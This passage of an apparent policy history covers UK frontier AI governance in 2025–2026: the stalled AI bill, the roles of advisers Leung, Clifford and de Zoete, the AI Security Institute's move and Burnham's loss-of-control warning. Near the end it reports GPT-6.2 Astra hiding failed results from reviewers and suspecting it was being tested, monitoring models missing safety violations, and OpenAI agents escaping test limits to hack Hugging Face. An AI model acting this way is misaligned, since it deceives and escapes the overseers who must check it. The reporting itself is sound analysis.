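Ministers were much less clear about what they would do instead. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, which Byrne had apparently asked about, and enclosed his article for The Times. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree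 how far the rules should go and even which risks they should address.

Narayan gave his fullest answer in a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he added that the government would not look to law alone. He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. His point was that institutions with expertise matter more than new statutes.

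The comparison also works against him, because Parliament gave the factory inspectors laws to enforce. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no power to make a company show them anything, which is the opposite of the problem Narayan described.

### A power in the cyber security bill

On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government took a step toward binding rules by proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow.

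In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. Under this reading, if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that ministers had added these powers at the last stage when substantial changes were possible, leaving Parliament about a day to examine them.

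If Smith was right, the clause was the closest Labour had come to a binding duty on frontier developers. It would still have been narrower than the 2024 promise, because it depended on a model's use in essential services and would not have changed the institute's legal status. The clause also fits the idea that safety policy survived by becoming security policy. But there is no public sign that anyone from the summit era proposed it, and ministers had many other reasons to worry about cyberattacks that autumn.

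The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, said that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Byrne's committee listed ten gaps, including no legal power to access models, no duty to report incidents, and no power to restrict or stop a model's use. It praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access before release, or that a company would act when the institute judged a model less safe than the company did.

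The committee based its case for legislation partly on economic growth. Like Clifford in 2023, its members argued that AI would spread only if people trusted it, but they concluded that Britain needed new laws. The same argument can therefore support either binding or voluntary rules.

### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed requiring independent testing before release by law, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and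 making the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

This was a more serious retreat than the refusal of Sobel's ban, because Labour had planned to turn voluntary safety commitments into duties, and Reynolds was now arguing against a duty central to that plan. His position is compatible with Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" only because Narayan had not specified where legislation would be necessary.

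Reynolds had a real problem, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain is a small enough market that a company could delay a release there without losing much money. The Guardian, which Constantin cites, reported that officials also feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. They had reason to value that access, since the institute had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

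The evidence that a law would have this effect is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU already has binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models and Britain does not, so the gap of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how many more releases companies might delay or withhold under such rules. But the EU is a much larger market, and companies might accept rules there that they would not accept from Britain alone.

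The voluntary system also doesn't guarantee access. In September 2026, companies withheld models from the institute at the White House's request. A British law might not have helped, since a company facing conflicting demands from London and Washington would probably obey Washington. Byrne answered Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. This would give ministers some leverage over products on sale to the public, but much less over a model that a company is still testing in California.

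### What the summit-era people said about it

Clifford came closest to giving public advice on the law. In 2023 he told MPs that companies could walk away from the testing agreement, which was the weakness the law was meant to fix. In the Action Plan he wanted ministers to settle the rules for frontier models "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential", but he left open whether those rules should be binding. Both delays in 2025 came while he was Starmer's adviser, so he could have argued for or against the bill in private. There is no public evidence that he did, and his job description did not cover the bill.

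Hogarth called for government oversight before his appointment and warned against premature regulation in May 2024. He made both statements before Labour took office, and neither shows what he thought of its narrower proposal.

Leung had the clearest earlier record of supporting binding rules. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper she wrote with Anderljung and others, treated industry self-regulation as only a first step and argued that governments would need to set standards and make companies comply. Anderljung was still making a similar case in 2025, when he, Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. Leung was by then a government official, and his later views are not evidence of hers.

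She and de Zoete do not appear to have taken a public position on Labour's bill. The institute is named on the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release issued on the day of Narayan's speech, but several public bodies issued it jointly and it expresses government policy. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Officials are not supposed to campaign for laws that ministers have not agreed to, and the institute's staff also needed to stay on good terms with the companies. Their silence therefore does not show whether they wanted the law, opposed it, or were arguing about it internally.

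It is therefore hard to call the episode a defeat for expert advisers, because nobody has shown that they pushed for the law. The Labour Party made the promise, and the reasons given for delaying it were American politics, investment and copyright. Advisers could help design a law that ministers wanted, but there is no example here of advisers persuading ministers to pass one they no longer wanted. A week after the institute's directors warned Burnham about frontier AI, his business secretary was still arguing against compulsory testing.

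The summit-era advisers and officials may have had more effect on the law through their work in 2023. They got companies to share models voluntarily, and the institute then became good enough at testing them that ministers did not want to risk losing access. Without that access, Reynolds and his officials would have had less reason to avoid legislating.

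## An institute official becomes the Prime Minister's AI adviser, August 2025 to July 2026

The institute's expertise also helped its staff get senior posts elsewhere in government. On 15 August 2025, about two weeks after Clifford left, Starmer made Jade Leung his AI adviser. She remained the institute's chief technology officer. In the same month Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, became the senior official for AI in DSIT. Both had helped build the institute, which tests AI for dangers, and their new jobs also covered growth.

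### The remit

The government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that Leung would help to "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". It did not define "transformative AI", which researchers usually use to mean AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Leung was to split her time between No 10 and the institute, but the government did not publish how many days she would spend at each. The Cabinet Office later called both jobs "full-time roles", which cannot have been literally true.

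The table compares her published terms with Clifford's.

| | Clifford, January 2025 | Leung, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Opportunities Adviser | AI adviser |
| Purpose | Seize the opportunities of AI and push forward the Action Plan | Unlock the benefits of transformative AI and prepare for its impacts |
| Specific tasks | Four: industry growth and adoption, talent, relations with companies, sovereign capability | None |
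| Team | Staff from No 10 and DSIT | Not mentioned |
| Reports to | The prime minister and the technology secretary | The same |
| Pay | Unpaid | Not mentioned |
| Post at the institute | Member of the advisory board | Chief technology officer |

Leung's remit is broader and vaguer. Her title no longer includes the word "opportunities", and her remit leaves out the Action Plan and adds preparation. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the subheading of her announcement is only about "unlocking the benefits" of AI, and the government tied the job to economic growth and to the Plan for Change, Starmer's programme for government.

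Neither remit contains the word "safety" or "risk". "Impacts" could equally mean people losing their jobs or people losing control of AI. In the trade press, Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) replaced "impacts" with "risks", but also linked the appointment to the delivery of the Action Plan. AI Magazine (2025) described the task as making Britain the global leader in AI governance, though the government had not used the word "governance".

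No 10 was more specific about the role when it looked for Leung's successor in October 2026. The new adviser would deal with AI's effects on jobs, especially for new graduates, and advise on frontier AI and public services, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

### From an investor to a specialist in testing

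Clifford had spent his career among founders and investors, and he had written the plan he was advising on. Leung's background was in AI governance. She has a doctorate in the subject from Oxford and worked for almost three years as head of research and partnerships at GovAI, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as a policy adviser and rose to governance lead. She therefore came to testing from policy, and she was mainly interested in what governments and companies should do with the results.

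This probably changed which questions the prime minister's adviser could answer without asking somebody else. When a company announces a model it describes as dangerous, the prime minister needs to know whether to believe it. The institute's researchers might give the model a simulated company network to break into and record how far it gets. Somebody then has to judge whether real networks are better defended, whether the model would do better with more computing power, and who else will have a similar model in six months. Leung supervised this kind of work for part of every week. Clifford knew the institute well from its advisory board, but he did not run its tests.

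Clifford, however, was better placed than Leung to say whether an investor would put money into a British data centre or what would make a start-up leave for California. His remit also made him an ambassador to the leading AI companies. The government did not publicly give Leung that task, perhaps because it would have been awkward for her to court those companies while her institute was testing their models.

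Leung may also have found it harder than Clifford to threaten to leave over a disagreement. She was already an official, and both of her jobs depended on the government she was advising. The government had appointed Clifford directly from outside, as Feryal Clark, then AI minister, told Parliament in January 2025, and he had his own businesses to go back to.

But Leung had unusually good access. In October 2025 Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the institute "reports directly to me". As adviser, Leung could take what she had learned at the institute to Starmer and the technology secretary, both senior to Narayan, without going through him or the institute's director. For anyone who wanted the prime minister to hear about frontier risk early, this arrangement was better than any in the previous year. There is no public record of what she told Starmer.

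Leung was also more familiar with questions of economic growth than her publications suggest. In May 2025, three months before her appointment, she spoke at a meeting of 60 experts in Sydney run by the United States Studies Centre. *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI*, the centre's record of the meeting, describes a degree of consensus that AI policy should serve national and economic security as well as protect people from harm, and that the choice between safeguards and innovation could be a false one. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks to individuals, so these may not be Leung's views. But she had taken part in discussions that connected safety, security and the economy before Starmer gave her a job that covered all three.

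### The reaction to her appointment

Clifford warmly welcomed the appointment, calling Leung a "major upgrade on the last AI adviser", meaning himself, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). He mentioned her experience of frontier AI companies, venture capital and government, and said she would do an amazing job of ensuring that Britain was "an AI winner". He did not mention safety, but that does not prove that the two agreed about growth. He was congratulating a colleague on a post whose announced purpose was mostly economic, so it would have been odd to discuss loss of control.

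There was little public argument about whether the appointment was good for safety. Most coverage repeated the government's announcement, and no prominent critic seems to have complained that Starmer was putting a safety expert to work on growth. Later events are still relevant to the arguments for and against the appointment.

People worried about frontier risk had good reason to welcome her. She had worked on testing AI for dangerous abilities, while her predecessor's job had been to promote AI, and she would see new test results long before most politicians. Starmer chose her rather than another investor, which suggests that he, or someone advising him, wanted this kind of knowledge in No 10.

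One argument against the arrangement is that the institute could not easily spare its chief technology officer for part of the week. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute struggled to recruit because it could pay most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and that some of them had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If much of her time in Downing Street went on data centres and trade deals, the government was using scarce safety expertise for work that many other people could have done. Her reputation might also have made the growth programme look more careful than it was.

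### The work credited to her

Leung gave up both posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and took part-time advisory roles. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up the institute, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". The Cabinet Office also wrote that she had supported work on national security. Her part in founding the institute is well documented, but her role in the other work is much harder to confirm.

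The growth zones for data centres came from Clifford's plan. Before Leung became adviser, ministers had already named the first site, Culham, and opened applications for more. On 13 November 2025 the government announced changes to speed up electricity grid connections and a zone in North Wales, which it expected to create 3,450 local jobs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th November 2025* (2025). A South Wales zone followed within about a week. techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package* lists its expected benefits as £10 billion of investment and 5,000 jobs over ten years. Each zone would get £5 million to help local people and businesses use AI.

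Counting another in North East England, there were then four zones. Leung was adviser when ministers announced the two Welsh zones, and she may have helped to choose sites or bring in companies. But she did not set up the scheme, and the only evidence that she worked on it is that Narayan thanked her.

Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the Ukraine agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain became the first foreign partner given access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that holds data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield. Developers use the data to train AI models to recognise tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. In return, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies.

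The agreement included pilot projects with three British start-ups. One, which was about to begin at a British defence site, uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. Another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Three days after the signing, a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

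The *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed, is about building "next-generation, AI-enabled armed forces", which is very different from testing whether a chatbot will help someone to make a weapon. It creates no legal obligations and leaves delivery to senior defence officials. Its plans for "joint assurance" and for research on AI assurance and cyber security come closest to Leung's field. Neither document mentions her. Someone with her background could have asked for those provisions, but defence ministries have their own reasons to check that weapons work.

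Burnham had been prime minister for only five weeks when he signed the agreement, so work on it probably started under Starmer, during Leung's time as adviser. If she did secure it, this would be the clearest case of a summit-era safety specialist helping to bring AI into military use, and it would strongly support the view that such specialists recast safety as national security. Narayan was in a position to know, but his word alone is weak evidence. He was writing a farewell, in which ministers tend to be generous, and in the same sentence he credited her with establishing a scheme that had started before she arrived.

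The evidence for her work on national security is better, although it comes mainly from her other job. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of fears about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, who had by then replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, published an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned business leaders that AI could now find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had previously needed rare experts. Their warning drew on the institute's tests of Mythos.

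As chief technology officer, Leung was presumably responsible for much of the technical work behind that warning. This is a rare case where research by a team that summit-era people built clearly reached ministers and led them to act within days. It doesn't show that her role in No 10 made a difference, because Kendall could have received the same findings through Narayan, Ilott or the institute's director.

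In an interview the following month, Leung said what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology" compared with the governments that had to respond to it. That worry is about preparation, the less developed half of her remit, and is compatible with wanting the government to adopt AI faster.

### Ilott and the two halves of AI policy

As interim director general for AI, one rank below the department's most senior official, Ilott oversaw both the institute and the growth programme. The UK government listed no other responsibilities for the post.

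The effect of such an arrangement depends a good deal on the person. Suppose the institute finds a serious flaw in a company's next model while the company is planning a large data centre in a growth zone. If separate senior officials oversaw growth and testing, each would argue their side and a minister would have to decide. If one official oversaw both, the disagreement could end before a minister heard about it. An official who cared most about the flaw could stop the growth team from promising the company anything until it had dealt with the problem, while one under pressure to announce investment could ask the testers to wait.

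Ilott knew how the institute worked and what its researchers needed, so he might explain its budget to the Treasury better than a newcomer would. He could also have its staff advise on the security of data centres or on AI tools that departments wanted to buy. This would spread safety expertise through the growth programme, but each request would take people away from research on loss of control, which no department has an obvious reason to request.

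Ilott did not control every route to ministers. Narayan said the institute reported directly to him, Hogarth chaired it, and Leung worked for the prime minister, which made it harder for Ilott to bury an unwelcome finding. But Hogarth and Leung had been Ilott's colleagues at the institute's founding, so an outsider might not have found this check very reassuring.

By London Tech Week in 2026, Ilott's brief had grown to cover online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology and robotics as well as AI, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*. In this list, "AI opportunities" had become "AI adoption and preparedness", which resembles the two halves of Leung's remit. The institute was now one of his many responsibilities, which could mean less protection for it or just less interference.

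The institute does not appear to have suffered under him. The Star put its government backing at £360 million, presumably over several years, while the institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The sum is consistent with Ilott having defended the institute, but also with ministers having decided, after Mythos, that they could not do without it. Burnham's government evidently valued him, because it chose him to lead its new AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, August 2026).

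### What changed after the handover

If the adviser had much influence, government policy should have changed in the six months or so after Leung replaced Clifford. Three policies were in progress, or were supposed to be, both before and after the handover.

The growth zones moved faster. The government took applications between February and August 2025 and announced sites between August and the following February. Kendall wrote to Parliament in November 2025 that there was "no path to growth without tech and AI front and centre" (UK Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 she said in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* that the government had launched four zones. So the most visible progress on Clifford's main idea came after he had left and a safety specialist had replaced him. One would expect the opposite if the government's emphasis depended on the adviser's interests. The most likely explanation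 is that data centres take time to arrange and that officials were finishing what they had begun.

The government made no progress on legislation for the most powerful models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark answered that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had still not introduced a bill and blamed "competing priorities". Leung had co-written a 2023 paper in favour of binding standards. The outcome does not show whether she no longer wanted such a law, did not press for it, or pressed for it and lost.

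Ministers' language about loss of control is most likely to show an effect, since language is easy to change. On 17 December 2025 Narayan told MPs that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control over advanced AI, and that it "warrants close attention". In January 2026 a government minister in the Lords discussed the opportunities and risks of "transformative AI" and the institute's role in spotting routes to superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The phrase matches Leung's remit, and ministers may well have picked it up from her or from officials who worked with her.

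However, Kyle had already raised the danger from models themselves in February 2025, when Clifford was adviser. Ministers' answers also partly reflected what they were asked. The December and January questions were directly about autonomous systems and superintelligence, whereas the July question was about legal powers.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the ministers changed at about the same time as the adviser. Kyle left DSIT in September 2025, about three weeks after Leung's appointment, and Narayan had replaced Clark by October. Anything that changed that autumn could be due to the new ministers. The policies that stayed the same are more useful evidence. The government kept building growth zones and putting off the law under a different adviser, technology secretary and AI minister. Starmer was prime minister throughout, and Ilott was in charge of the officials, so either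 of them is a better candidate than Leung for explaining the continuity.

The argument for sovereignty is another sign that Clifford's ideas lasted after he left government. In April 2026, nine months after his departure, Kendall called for a "decisive move towards backing more British AI companies" in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. Much as Clifford had in the Action Plan, she argued that this would give the country more control and leverage. That August, Narayan praised the Ukraine agreement as "AI sovereignty in practice". Although Leung advised the government throughout this period, the public argument was still largely her predecessor's.

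In July 2026 it was the prime minister who changed, while Leung stayed on as AI adviser. Her job changed more in Burnham's first week than AI policy had visibly changed in her first six months. Within four days Burnham had created the AI Taskforce to direct the government's whole AI strategy, and the prime minister's AI adviser would now support it, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

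## The AI Taskforce and the return of Sunak's adviser, 2026

Four months before Burnham abolished DSIT, the department hired Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser and an organiser of the Bletchley summit, to bring in investment. By the end of August he was director of the AI Security Institute. In November he co-signed the letter about AI's risks that Burnham quoted to MPs.

### De Zoete's return

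De Zoete joined DSIT in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on investment and AI, as Trendall reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). His role was to meet investors and business leaders, attract foreign money and help British technology companies grow. Trendall understood that he would also represent Britain at international meetings and have some part in AI policy. The government's spokesperson mentioned only investment and "the UK's AI leadership".

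DSIT said that his appointment complied with civil service rules, but it did not disclose his hours, salary or grade, or say whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else. Those rules allow exceptions to open competition, so DSIT could have followed them and still picked him directly.

He was an unusual choice for a Labour government. He had been digital director of Vote Leave, a campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and had worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser. According to Trendall, his job under Sunak had formally been a civil service post too. He still left when Sunak lost office, so that status had not given him the usual job security of a civil servant.

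Trendall reported the reaction of only one Labour politician, Josh Simons, an MP who had recently been the minister for digital identity. Simons called de Zoete "exactly what we need more of". He wanted Britain to use AI for productivity and the public good, and thought the political debate about it was "somewhat hysterical". De Zoete praised the government's "great strides on AI and tech" and hoped to make Britain "the place for tech and AI". Neither man mentioned safety in the remarks Trendall quoted.

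In August de Zoete became the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its head of safety in 2023, became chief strategy officer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* describes Burnikell as joining from DSIT, but the institute had been part of DSIT, and he was a senior manager there at the end of 2024, so he may only have changed jobs inside it. The article mentions no competition for either post.

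Ilott and Leung had moved from testing AI toward wider jobs that included growth. De Zoete moved in the opposite direction. Labour first brought him back because he knew investors and had himself put money into more than a hundred start-ups. In March his job was to talk about investment, and in November it was to warn the government about risk, so his public statements from either month are a poor guide to his beliefs.

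It is not clear who chose him for either post. Kanishka Narayan was AI minister both times and probably had a say. If so, the decision to bring back a summit-era adviser came from a Labour minister who served both Starmer and Burnham and had no part in the 2023 summit.

### How the AI Taskforce works

Burnham's July reorganisation put one unit, the AI Taskforce, in charge of directing the government's AI strategy and getting the public sector to use AI. The Taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade apparently took over much of DSIT's work, and Narayan held posts in both places.

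According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. Patrick Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Ilott joined in August as the senior official. Vallance was no longer a minister by then, so he could take a disagreement with Narayan to the prime minister but had no clear authority to give the taskforce's officials orders.

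The government said it had learned from the Vaccine Taskforce, as Clifford and others had in 2023, and praised that unit's "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". That description fits Vallance's post better than the new unit he chairs, which answers to two people other than the Prime Minister.

Narayan's right to attend Cabinet was also a limited gain, because until July a technology secretary who ran her own department had been a full member. Narayan was more junior, though he could concentrate on AI.

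The Cabinet Office announcement was almost entirely about growth. Burnham wanted AI to drive "good growth in every postcode". Vallance, who also became chair of the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor, a regional development project, at the same time, talked about public services and prosperity. Narayan came closest to mentioning safety when he listed "secure our country" among the aims.

This is some evidence against the view that summit-era people moderated Labour's policy. When Burnham set this remit, Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser and Ilott ran AI policy in DSIT. Few officials were better placed to get a sentence about frontier risk into it. But new prime ministers often settle the structure of government with a few close allies before taking office, and nobody may have consulted Leung or Ilott.

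### What the institute gained and what it risked

The institute may have moved because it already reported to Narayan, whose main office became the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The move put it in the same organisation as the prime minister's own staff.

The move brought the institute closer to the people who can act on its warnings. If its testers had found, while it was inside DSIT, that a new model could break into the kind of network hospitals use, they would have had to persuade a department with no authority over hospitals. The Cabinet Secretary can ask every department to check its defences, as Burnham told her to do after the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November. The move also made the institute harder to ignore in a dispute over money.

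The institute's independence is most at risk when its findings are inconvenient. In November Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter to him, and No 10 put it on the government's website the same afternoon. The letter's warning supported an announcement he was making. There is no evidence that he or Starmer ever suppressed a finding, but no law would stop a prime minister from keeping an unwelcome letter private.

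The institute's work could also conflict with that of the AI Taskforce, which wants departments to adopt AI quickly. If the testers found a serious weakness in a system that the taskforce was about to put into every jobcentre, both sides would report to Narayan, and the taskforce's senior official would be Ilott, the institute's former director. His experience might help him take the problem seriously, but no outside body would insist on it.

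The institute also has a diplomatic role. Taylor described it as a way for Britain to keep in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents. Burnham has since given it the job of proposing international standards for his G20 initiative. Other governments may find it harder to treat the institute's research as neutral if the institute also drafts Britain's negotiating proposals.

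MPs had already struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne wrote to de Zoete to complain that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He needed the institute's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work.

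The delay began before de Zoete took over, and the institute was changing its director and its place in government, so disorganisation seems a likelier explanation than evasion. The institute did appear on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had given evidence first, followed by representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

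But the move leaves it unclear who scrutinises the institute. Byrne's committee examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the public bodies attached to it, and the institute is no longer in a department of that kind. On 30 November, the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on the institute's own website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

### Leung steps back

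On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung, who was giving up both her posts, would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She would also take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said she would continue to give strategic advice on AI safety and security.

The second title is notable because the taskforce's published remit had contained almost nothing about security. Leung's appointment gave it at least one adviser whose subject was the danger from AI. But she had less authority than before, because a vice-chair and part-time adviser has to persuade others to run tests that a chief technology officer can assign to a team of researchers.

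The government promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course", and No 10 was looking for one in October. The government does not appear to have named anyone by early December. If the post was empty, Burnham made his strongest statement on AI safety without a dedicated AI adviser in No 10. The advice he cited in public came from the institute's directors.

### The letter of 29 November

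In a four-page letter, De Zoete and Burnikell argued that companies were handing more of the work of building AI to AI systems, and that people were becoming less able to check those systems.

The institute explained the first argument more fully in a paper it published the following day. AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments at the leading companies, while people still mostly set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. If the process ever ran without human involvement, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

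The letter included figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI's researchers each directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. The OpenAI and METR figures come from ai-monitor's German summary of the letter, *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

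Faster research matters for safety partly because dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would arrive sooner, leaving testers less time to find them and developers less time to build protections. Each generation of AI would also have more influence on the next, so a fault in one model could carry over into its successors.

On the second argument, the directors wrote that there was no known way to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

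Their evidence included the scale of Anthropic's internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at once, according to ai-monitor. An automated monitor had flagged around 100,000 records of the agents' activity, and people had looked at about 50 of them. A company with that many agents has to use AI to monitor them, so the quality of the monitoring AI becomes very important.

The institute had tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When the model reviewed records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known safety violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, as Faisal reported, perhaps because it accepted the other model's explanations too readily. GPT-6.2 Astra also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of test runs it suspected that it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise this.

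The directors stated firmly what was already true, including that there was no reliable way to control a model's behaviour. They were more cautious about the future. They wrote that they believed AI "could" outrun oversight on the current course, but that they remained "highly uncertain" about this and about how far the automation of research would go.

The letter was about loss of control, one of the four subjects at the Bletchley summit. Two people who had worked on AI safety in 2023 were raising it again under the name of a security institute. If de Zoete had recast safety to suit Labour, one would expect an appeal to economic growth, but the passages that Burnham read aloud contain no such appeal. However, the prime minister was receptive by November, so the letter does not show what either director would have written to a minister who wanted to hear only about growth.

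### What Burnham did with it

Burnham told the chair at the start of his appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he had "something significant to say about AI". He made his announcement when Byrne asked about the danger of losing control. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he read out the directors' statement of uncertainty in full.

Burnham's own wording was stronger. He told the committee that self-improving AI seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed those words to the letter, but in the official transcript they are Burnham's comment on it. His written statement said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and did not include the directors' doubts.

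He proposed four principles:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes such as medicine, and developers should keep the most powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

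Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's help to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That evening he sent the MPs a two-page follow-up, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

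The new committee corrects part of the July design, because it is responsible for both the opportunities of AI and managing it safely. Rewriting the AI Taskforce's remit as well would be a stronger sign of lasting change, but Burnham does not seem to have done so.

G20 leaders' agreements are normally political commitments without legal force, and the leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. The G20 plan also depends on other countries. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could lead on safeguards against loss of control but needed the United States and China to take part. At home, the government put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow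 talks would therefore give ministers a reason to delay the law.

### Whether people or events changed the policy

Burnham became prime minister in July with an AI policy about growth. By the end of November he was warning about loss of control. The table lists the events in between and the earlier ones needed to understand them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Part played by summit-era people |
|---|---|---|
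| March | DSIT hires de Zoete to attract investment | De Zoete takes the post |
| July | OpenAI agents escape the limits of a test and hack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data | None |
| 24 July | Burnham creates the AI Taskforce and moves the institute | Leung and Ilott hold senior posts, but their part is not public |
| August | The institute gets new leaders | De Zoete and Burnikell take over |
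| Early September | A former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher goes public with warnings; MPs press for answers, and some for a ban on superintelligence | None known |
| September | Burnham promises to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Not known |
| By 28 September | Several heads of state call for control of frontier models | Not known |
| 18 November | Byrne's committee calls for legal safeguards | The institute had given evidence |
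| 27 November | A cyberattack hits the DWP | None |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Not known |
| 29 November | The institute's directors write to Burnham | De Zoete and Burnikell sign the letter |
| 30 November | Burnham calls for an international agreement | He quotes the letter |

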